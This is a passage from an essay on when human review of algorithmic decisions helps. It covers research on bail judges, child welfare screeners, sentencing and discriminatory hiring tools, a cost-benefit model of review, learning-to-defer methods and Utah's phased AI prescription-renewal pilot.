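Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the system overrode it about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. The two groups also did not differ by experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. The only background that distinguished them was police work. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

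To find where the better and weaker judges diverged, the researchers built one model for each group that imitated its decisions using only the facts that go into the risk score. The two models performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the score itself. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from how the judges used information outside the score.

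The judges received some of that information in a report that came with each score. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a witness, although both facts predicted misconduct.

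The weaker judges also reacted more to news about other people. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. Another judge had usually released that defendant, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next person in court. The weaker judges still treated this vivid event as a reason to override the system, and their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

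Such inconsistency can cancel out the benefit of real knowledge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier bail study in which a model trained to copy the judges' decisions prevented misconduct better than the judges did. The model had none of their private information, but it applied their usual reasoning the same way every time.

In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The better judges were also 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage may come from these conditions rather than from choosing the right people to release.

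Pressure to follow the system does not necessarily fix bad overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the judges' re-election votes. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

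### Child welfare staff and the wrong scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what reviewers do when a system is plainly wrong. The county runs a telephone line for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 it gave them a tool that turns government records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

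The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some facts about families as zero when the true values were higher. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off.

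Staff investigated 66% of all reports the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They more reliably noticed when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff were about equally likely to investigate families who should have had the mandatory mark whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal risk was more than 12 points too low.

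The investigations provide some evidence that these were good decisions. In the same 11-to-15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Selective labels limit this evidence, because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in families that staff chose not to investigate. An opened case also doesn't prove that a child was in danger, since it reflects another county employee's decision.

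The corrected scores are also an imperfect reference standard, because the tool's prediction could be wrong even with the right inputs. Some scores also changed because officials had updated a family's records after the call, for example by naming a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could produce such an update and make the original decision to investigate look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these updates probably affected the scores less than the computer fault did.

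Differences in how the two groups worked may explain why these staff caught errors while most of the bail judges lost accuracy. The staff spoke to the caller and could open the county's database, which still held the correct records. If a staff member saw many earlier reports about a family next to a low score, she had a fact she could check and that the score had plainly missed. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that already listed the facts in the score. The hearings rarely lasted five minutes, and the judges typically asked no questions.

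The judges also had a harder task, because their system was working as intended and they could improve on it only by predicting better than a sound formula. The child welfare study tested whether staff departed from the displayed score more often when it was miscalculated. It didn't compare all their overrides with what would have happened if the county had followed every score. Staff also declined to investigate many families the tool had correctly marked, and the study doesn't establish how many of those decisions were right.

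Training may also have mattered. The staff had learned to assess families from the raw records before the county introduced the scoring tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues questioned whether people who joined later would catch as many errors.

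## Can values that are hard to write down justify review?

The bail judges had a single lawful goal, so researchers could score their overrides against it. Most decisions serve several goals, and a system can predict the outcome for one goal perfectly and still decide badly. A model might correctly predict that an operation would let an elderly patient live eight months longer than going home would, but if she wants to go home, operating on her would be wrong.

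Some of these missing values are easy to add. A hospital can ask patients what they want and record the answer, and a benefits agency can set a higher income limit for families with a disabled child. Others are much harder to add, because nobody can list every misfortune that should excuse a late form, or say how many months a sincere apology should take off a sentence. The argument that values justify human review depends on the ones nobody can write down in advance.

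A value judgement requires a reviewer only if the right answer depends on something about the particular case. If a model estimates that a defendant has a 35% chance of reoffending, someone has to decide whether 35% counts as high risk, and whether the cut-off should be lower for violent crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice rather than an empirical one, but a legislature can make it once, for everybody.

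### Equity, rules and standards

Aristotle gave the classic argument for such a person in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms, and human conduct is too varied for any general statement to be right every time. When the lawmaker did not foresee a case, the judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have if he had known of it. Aristotle called this correction of the law equity.

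The South African applicant who received her cousin's R900 needed someone to correct a fact. Suppose instead that a former employer pays an applicant R700 that it has owed her for three months' work. The money is hers and it arrived this month, so a monthly limit of R624 excludes her, although she earned only about R233 in each month she worked. A lawmaker who had thought of late wages would probably have spread them over the three months, so this is a case for equity. An applicant who earned R640 has a weaker claim, because whoever set the limit knew that some people would fall just above it. An official who helped her would be showing mercy.

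Lawyers discuss the same problem as a choice between rules and standards. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) illustrates this with speed limits. "Do not exceed 50 miles per hour" is a rule, whose content the lawmaker settles before anyone drives, while "Drive reasonably" is a standard, whose content a court settles afterwards. Rules are predictable and treat people alike, but standards let the decision-maker consider fog, an empty road or a passenger in labour.

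*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a dilemma for judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals. They must treat everyone equally and also respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

Conventional software works like a rule, because two people with the same inputs get the same output. Adding inputs makes the categories finer, but everyone in a category still gets the same treatment. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that software therefore cannot deliver individual justice, and that only human judgement can. He defines individual justice as assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, and accepts that it must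 be reconciled with both.

Any model trained on past cases fails this demanding definition, but so does an experienced magistrate who thinks "I have seen this kind of thing before". The argument also applies better to some software than to others. A scoring tool with a fixed list of inputs cannot take in an unexpected reason, but a language model can read a letter about late wages and respond to a point that no designer anticipated. It is therefore harder now to argue that only a person can take such a reason into account.

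Another difficulty, Huq argues, is that lawmakers often choose a rule to stop officials from considering anything else. A reviewer who makes exceptions to a speed limit is changing the law, and may have no authority to do so. Even with a standard, officials who apply it to thousands of cases tend to develop informal rules about which facts count. On this view, reviewers can contribute most where the law sets a standard and new kinds of case keep arriving.

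### Outcomes, a hearing and someone answerable

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Huq notes that it binds private companies and some public bodies but does not cover criminal and security investigations.

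Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains. Overseers are supposed to detect errors and discriminatory outcomes, among other dangers. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the GDPR requires a person's involvement to be meaningful, and the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. An official who signed refusals but couldn't reverse them would presumably satisfy neither law.

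One possible reason to give people a right to a human decision is that it will be a better decision. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the error until a conscientious official looked into it.

Taylor's story, like Petrov's, cannot show whether review helps on balance. Huq points out that if Taylor can appeal, so can applicants whom the system correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Reviewers will believe some of them. Money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and a benefit wrongly granted may leave a needier claimant without one. The record of overrides in courts and hiring gives no general reason to expect better outcomes.

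A second reason for review is that people want to be heard, even if it doesn't change the decision. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who felt an official had treated them fairly were more willing to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that other researchers have since challenged this evidence. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A claimant may have to listen to a hurried stranger go through her failings, and the stranger may dislike her. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot have said it was easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

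He also rejects mercy as the basis of a right, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. This is a good objection to a right but a weaker one to review itself, because a government might sensibly pay someone to grant mercy in a few cases without giving every applicant a claim to it.

The third reason is that somebody should have to answer for the decision. *Better together* treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, and credits two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, one of them about the credit-scoring company Schufa, with establishing the link between fairness and human intervention. Huq replies that automated decisions do have human reasons behind them, because people chose the data, the target and the inputs. They made these choices before they knew whom the decision would affect, which protects against favouritism. Those reasons explain why the system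 exists in its present form, but they do not give the applicant whose wages were late an answer, because the designers never considered her situation.

Huq takes the objection to blaming someone on the basis of statistics most seriously. He adapts a philosopher's example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen had been another colour, the friend's belief would have been different but the owner's would have been the same.

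A fraud score based on what similar people have done resembles the owner's belief, because an honest claimant and a dishonest one with the same profile get the same score. Punishing people for their scores gives them little reason to be honest. But the remedy is evidence about the individual, which a machine can have even when an official relies on stereotypes. Huq adds that most government uses of machine learning are predictions, and the objection does not apply to those.

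He finally proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The tool making the decision must have sound training data, meet industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality, so the term covers more than calibration of probabilities. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, similarly concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity, and that the law needs other ways to strengthen human agency.

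Huq thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, and that many questions courts settle have one. His criticism is of a general right that would also cover routine predictions, and it does not support automating moral judgements.

### Which values do reviewers apply?

Letting officials depart from a system for the sake of mercy or proportion helps only if they apply those values. The judges who departed from Virginia's sentencing tool offer some evidence on whether officials do. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began scoring nonviolent offenders on their risk of reoffending, to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared sentences before and after the change, and defendants who scored just above and just below the cut-off.

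Judges paid attention to the score. Defendants who just qualified for a leniency recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges had the final say, and they followed fewer than half of the tool's leniency recommendations. Total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders hardly changed, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

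Age was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. After the tool arrived, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. In the researchers' simulation, if judges had followed every recommendation, that increase would have been 15 points, and the young would have received sentences 53% longer relative to older defendants, rather than the actual 12%.

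Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research exaggerated judges' prediction errors by counting such leniency as a mistake. They tested two other explanations for the disappointing results. The first was that prison made people more likely to offend later, but they found that it reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The second was that the score was poor, and the evidence for this was less clear. Even their own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though both it and the official score could separate many defendants by risk.

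Nobody observed the judges' motives directly. In the later version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say only that the pattern of departures is "suggestive of alternative objectives". The judges' harsher treatment of Black defendants than of white defendants with the same high scores is harder to defend. In the 2019 version, racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. The discretion that protected young people from the tool also let judges treat defendants of different races differently, and a state that wanted to keep that protection would have to find a way to stop the unequal treatment.

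A defensible value may still be unfair if only some officials apply it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or set an amount of money to be paid before release. The researchers matched cases that looked alike in the court's data. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to what coin tosses would give.

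Matched cases may differ in ways the data omit, so perfect agreement is unlikely. But such differences affect one magistrate's cases as much as cases heard by two, so they cannot easily explain the gap between 76% and 55%. Much of the gap probably reflects which magistrate was on duty. The defendant's youth was one source of disagreement. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under, so a young defendant's chance of leniency depended on which of them heard the case.

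Something similar happened in America's federal courts after 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the national sentencing guidelines. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies also found wider racial disparities. He regards this as a warning about adding discretion to even a simple algorithm. He acknowledges that the variation does not show which sentences were wrong, but defendants' circumstances are unlikely to have suddenly become so much more varied.

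The Texas study also suggests how often magistrates respond to something unusual. For each magistrate, the researchers generated every simple decision tree that imitated the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. The cases that all of these trees got wrong made up between 2% and 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate.

The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of the unexplained cases and traced each one to a mistake in the data, charges in another county that the data did not show, or details raised at the hearing. Only the last of these looks like equity, and better records could fix the other two. With the unexplained cases set aside, decision trees of at most five levels reproduced 75% to 100% of each magistrate's remaining decisions.

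Much of what looks like individual judgement, then, may be a reviewer applying a private rule that differs from a colleague's. An office could replace these private rules with a public one and save its reviewers for cases that no rule fits. Manchanda and colleagues take no position on whether rules are better than standards, but they think people will always be needed to consider extenuating circumstances and correct faulty data.

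### Reviewers who know that a system discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers resist a system they know to be discriminatory, in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to "hire" for the sums or "lend" to in the game. They earned more if they chose well.

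Some professionals chose without help. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals therefore didn't have to detect the bias themselves, and the study could test how they responded to it.

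The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, so their review did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, perhaps because the German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In its summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

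The payments may have affected this result. The generic AI was more accurate on the data used to build it, at about 91% against 85%, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. Real employers create the same incentive, though. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance about when to override. A reviewer's own values are a poor safeguard if her employer rewards her for ignoring them and has never told her which values should take priority.

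### When review makes a bad system acceptable

Policymakers often hope that a person and a machine working together will provide both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of standards. Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this the "Better Together Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people, because human and machine decision-making are hard to combine.

Green examined 41 policies from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He writes that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking these policies call for. Because the policies are written as if people can, he argues, they allow a government to use a system that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

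Green's main legal example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court doubted the tool's quality and its fairness to defendants, but allowed judges to see the scores on condition that a score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this incoherent because the scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, and judges otherwise have no reason to look at them. He thinks the court should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to make it safe.

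Oversight can also shift blame from the software to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after their facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a crime. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers who used it. So did the police chief, who said on television that the investigation had failed, not the software. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

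At that error rate, careful review could not have made the system safe. About 4 of every 100 matches would be correct. A detective who recognised all four and mistakenly accepted only 5% of the other 96 would still pursue about five innocent people. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

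A reviewer's presence can hide how automated a decision is. Police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over who was charged and who could join a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's advice take the same precautions as if the system decided alone.

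Green would make agencies show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that it belongs in the decision at all. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, public tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
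|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is less trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is more trustworthy** | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the job. It would then publish its case, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Responsibility for a bad system would fall on the agency's leaders, who chose it, rather than on the clerk who failed to catch its errors.

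This would probably have stopped the Detroit system, whose faults the police already knew about. It would be less help to the applicant whose wages arrived late. An income limit needs little discretion, so the table would assign it to the algorithm, and an approval process could be well run without anyone thinking of late wages. The decision needs discretion only in rare cases that nobody can pick out beforehand, so some judgements have to wait until the case arises.

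Approval in advance and review afterwards can work together. An agency might get its system approved, then let reviewers depart from it as long as they publish their reasons. If several people appealed over late wages, the agency could see the pattern and change the rule so that back pay counted towards the months in which people had earned it. This would also ease the problem, identified by Binns, that human judgement may reach some people and not others. Claimants who never knew they could appeal would benefit when other people's appeals changed the rule.

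## When is a review worth its cost?

A reviewer whose overrides are mostly right can still cost more than she saves. When an office decides whether to send her a case, nobody knows yet if the system got it wrong, so the office has to estimate what a review will achieve on average.

Let q be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, d the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and L the loss that a correction avoids. On average, a review then saves qdL. But the system is right with a chance of 1 − q. If s is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision and M the loss this causes, the review does (1 − q)sM of damage on average. After subtracting the review cost, c, review pays when

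qdL − (1 − q)sM − c > 0.

Solving for q gives the error rate above which review is worthwhile:

q > (c + sM) / (dL + sM).

Suppose either kind of error costs $1,000 and a review costs $10. The table shows three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 claims, of which the system got 100 wrong.

| | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net gain after paying for review | Review pays if the system's error rate is above |
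|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 60%, spoils 2% | 60 | 18 | $32,000 | 4.8% |
| Corrects 60%, spoils 5% | 60 | 45 | $5,000 | 9.2% |
| Corrects 30%, spoils 5% | 30 | 45 | −$25,000 | 17.1% |

All three reviewers charge the same fee, so their thresholds differ only because of their mistakes. Spoiling 5% of correct decisions instead of 2% raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.2%, because most of the system's decisions are correct and there are many to spoil. The fee would have to rise from $10 to about $37 a review to have the same effect. Even if she worked for free, the reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of correct ones would do more harm than good whenever the system's error rate was below 7.7%.

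High stakes favour review much more when the system's errors cost more than the reviewer's. If both kinds of error cost $1 million instead of $1,000, the fee becomes trivial, but the same reviewer's threshold is still 7.7%. If the system's errors cost $10,000 each and the reviewer's only $1,000, her threshold falls to about 1%.

Finding the numbers is the hard part. An office can estimate d and s by giving reviewers old cases with known answers, but it may struggle to put a price on a wrongly refused grant. Researchers have estimated the trade-off in dollars for chest X-rays and tested cut-offs for automation in fact-checking.

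### Choosing which cases to review

A system that is wrong 3% of the time overall may be wrong 20% of the time on some kinds of cases, so an office can often do better by reviewing those cases than by reviewing everything or nothing.

The simplest way to choose assumes a perfect reviewer, who corrects every error and spoils nothing. Then d = 1 and s = 0, and the condition shrinks to

q > c / L.

This is the reject rule that C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters. The machine should hand a character to a person when the chance of misreading it exceeds the cost of the handover divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, the office would send people every claim on which the system was less than 99% sure. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and it also goes wrong when the reviewer is fallible. If the reviewer who corrects 60%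 of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones checked claims with a 2% chance of error, as the rule requires, the office would lose an average of $47 on each.

Chow's rule selects cases for review using only the machine's chance of error, so it works poorly when the same cases are hard for both machine and person. Suppose an eye clinic has 100 blurred photographs, on which its software errs 30% of the time and its doctors 35%. It also has 100 sharp photographs of an unusual condition, on which the software errs 10% of the time and the doctors 2%. The doctors have time for 100 photographs. If they follow Chow's rule and review the blurred ones, the clinic makes 45 errors, five more than the software would have made alone. If they review the sharp ones, it makes 32.

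A method called learning to defer trains a program to make this comparison. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), David Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, and later researchers extended it to choosing among several experts. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use past cases and a sample of an expert's decisions to train a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides whether to use the prediction or ask the expert. Training penalizes the program for its own errors on cases it keeps and for the expert's errors on cases it defers.

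Training a program by minimising its raw count of errors is difficult, because a small adjustment to the program usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise a smoother substitute. They prove that it is consistent, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough program, minimising it leads to the best rule for the original problem.

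Comparing the two error rates is equivalent to using the review formula when each error costs $1 and the review is free. A review lowers the error rate by the share of decisions it corrects minus the share it spoils, or qd − (1 − q)s. In learning to defer, however, the expert usually decides without seeing the program's answer, so an office that trained its program on decisions people made before they had the system could misjudge how well they would do with it.

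### Dividing up doctors' time

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, asked how best to use a fixed supply of expert time, a problem they call triage. They studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by high blood sugar. Write g(x) for the algorithm's expected error on photograph x, and f(x, k) for the doctors' expected error if they spend k units of effort on it, for example if k doctors grade it independently. The triage score is

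f(x, k) − g(x).

The algorithm grades the photographs with the highest scores, where doctors would do worst compared with it, and doctors grade the rest. If a clinic has enough doctors to grade every photograph once and the algorithm grades half the photographs, two doctors can grade each of the others.

Doctors working without the algorithm made errors on roughly 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on 4%. Triage, which divided the photographs between them, lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, but its error rate was far above its average on a small group that could go to doctors. A clinic that considered a machine's error much worse than a doctor's might therefore still automate many cases by giving the algorithm only photographs from the group on which it made no errors.

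Raghu and colleagues measured uncertainty as m(1 − m), where m is the algorithm's estimate of the probability of disease. This measure is highest when the estimate is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Using it to choose cases for doctors to review gave better results than full automation. Training separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors worked better still.

But triage kept the total amount of grading by doctors fixed, so its lower error rate does not show that the grading was worth paying for. If a clinic paid $10 for each grading and bought as many gradings as it had photographs, it would spend $10,000 per 1,000 photographs to avoid five errors that the algorithm alone would have made. Whether $2,000 per avoided error is a good price depends on whether a patient would have lost some of her sight or the next check-up would have caught the error.

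### Reviewing part of a case

An office can also save time by asking reviewers about only part of each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided the assessment into ten aspects, such as novelty and experimental design, and had a language model rate each paper on all ten. A statistical model then used these ratings, along with human ratings of a few aspects, to predict the average score the paper's human reviewers had given it.

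Predictions made from the AI's ratings alone missed the reviewers' average score by about 0.7 points. Adding one well-chosen human rating reduced the error to less than 0.55 when GPT-5-mini supplied the AI ratings. With two or three of the ten human ratings, most of the selection methods were as accurate as predictions made from all ten, so Tan and colleagues write that their approach uses only 20–30% of the human information. With the less accurate ratings from Gemini 2.0 Flash, matching the accuracy of all ten took four or five human ratings.

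The best methods looked for aspects on which a human rating would add the most to the prediction. In the simplest case, the value of asking about an aspect is

β²V,

where V is the variance in the human rating that the AI's ratings cannot predict, and β is how strongly this unpredicted part affects the final score. Both have to be large. Suppose people and the AI disagree wildly about a paper's layout, but layout hardly affects the score. Then V is large and β is close to zero, and asking a person about layout is a waste of time. A method that simply sought out the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers disagreed most did worse than the methods based on value. The aspects selected most often were originality and the rigour of the evidence.

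Choosing different aspects for each paper also did worse than asking about the same few every time. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the size of their data set, since a method that adapts to each paper has to learn more from the same number of examples. An office with only a few thousand past cases might do best with a short, fixed list of questions.

The reviewers in the study wrote complete reviews rather than answering a short list of questions. The researchers used a language model to extract ratings from those reviews, and they describe the experiment as an offline approximation. A reviewer asked only about rigour would still have to read most of the paper, so 20–30% of the ratings could take far more than 20–30% of the time. The study also measured how well a few ratings predict reviewers' decisions, not whether those decisions were good. A reviewer with a fixed list of questions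 is also less likely to notice an exception that the questions don't cover.

### Delay, queues and other work

The review cost c includes the harm from delay as well as the reviewer's pay. If waiting for a reviewer does $10 of harm to the average applicant, a review that takes $10 of pay costs $20 in total, and the threshold for the best reviewer in the table rises from 4.8% to 6.5%.

Delay grows quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of ten cases an hour, and arrival and handling times vary at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average case takes 1/(10 − a) hours from arrival to decision, where a is the average number arriving per hour. That is 30 minutes with eight arrivals an hour, one hour with nine, and two hours with nine and a half. Sending the reviewer a few more doubtful cases as a precaution therefore slows down the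 other cases in the queue, including urgent ones.

Reviewers could also use their time for other work. If a doctor spends ten minutes confirming a routine prescription, and spending that time with a patient would have been worth $40 to the patient, then c is at least $40, whatever the doctor earns. At $40, the threshold for the best reviewer would be 9.7%.

Utah began letting an AI system renew some prescriptions in January 2026, mainly because of these drawbacks of human review. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot is meant to shorten waits, reduce gaps in treatment and free up physicians. Matt Pavelle, who co-founded Doctronic, the company that runs the system, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Pavelle has a financial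 interest in the system, and some of that difficulty comes from drug prices, which faster renewals would not change. Still, if a patient runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor's approval, that gap in treatment is a drawback of review, even though it will not appear in any count of the system's errors.

An office can avoid the delay by reviewing decisions after they take effect, but some of the harm may already have happened by then, which makes L smaller. Checking a prescription the next day may be nearly as good as checking it beforehand if the danger builds up over months, but it may be useless if the first tablet causes an allergic reaction.

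### What an office learns from random checks

Some of the benefit of a review goes to later cases. The reviewer's decision can serve as a fresh label, meaning an example with an answer attached, which developers can use to retrain the system. Reviews can also reveal drift, a change in the world that makes a once-accurate system less accurate. If v is the value of what the office learns, a review pays when

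qdL − (1 − q)sM − c + v > 0.

A review that costs more money than it saves on its own case may still be worth doing if it helps the office learn how often the system is wrong. To learn that, the office has to choose some of the cases at random.

A hypothetical office makes 100,000 decisions a month. Its system marks 5,000 as doubtful, and reviewers check them all and find 400 errors, or 8%. The office also checks a random 1% of the other 95,000 decisions and finds 19 errors in 950, or 2%. Each of these checked decisions represents 100, so the office can estimate that about 1,900 of the 95,000 were wrong, nearly five times the number found among the doubtful decisions. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 1,100 to 3,000, but the office would have no estimate without the random check.

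Reviewing all the confident decisions would lose the office money. Their error rate is 2%, below even the best reviewer's threshold of 4.8%, so the office would lose about $18 on each one she checked. The random check is still useful because it would show if the error rate rose. At 6%, the next sample of 950 would contain about 57 errors instead of 19. A sample of 50 would be too small to show this reliably, since an increase from about one error to three could easily be chance.

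Reviewing only the cases a system is unsure about can miss drift entirely, because the system may still report high confidence after it starts making mistakes. For example, a reviewer who knew about the South African ruling on income would have found the bank check's new errors in a random sample. Random samples should include approvals, because people appeal only refusals.

Random checks also help an office decide which cases to send to people. A program that learns when to defer to experts needs examples of how they decide. If experts see only the cases that the current program sends them, nobody can tell how well they would have done on the rest.

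### Why review should taper

An office learns the most from its first reviews of a new system, because that is when it knows least about the system's error rate. Suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and the office employs the best reviewer in the table. She should review every decision if the rate is 10% and almost none if it is 1%.

In her first 250 reviews, she would change about 6 decisions if the system was good and about 20 if it was bad, so the office would soon have a fair idea which system it had. If the system was good, the office would have lost about $6,000 on those reviews. If the office had instead trusted a bad system from the start, it would have given up $3.2 million in net gains over the next 100,000 claims. Once the office has concluded that its system is good, further reviews add little, and it can review just an occasional random sample to check for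 drift.

Utah planned its prescription pilot in roughly this way. Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances, but cannot start new ones or change the dose. It checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

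| | Renewals that doctors check | When they check |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | All | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | All | Afterwards |
| Later patients | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked state officials to suspend the pilot. The officials refused. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the AI must prove consistently safe in each phase before the next begins, that the last phase would use random sampling, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot.

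Reviewing this many patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If something never happens in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. So if none of 250 patients had a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. With 1,250 patients, it could be as high as 0.24%. A mistake that seriously harmed one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear in either group. The list also has about 190 drugs, so checking 250 patients would leave many drugs with few checks or none.

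### The first results from Utah

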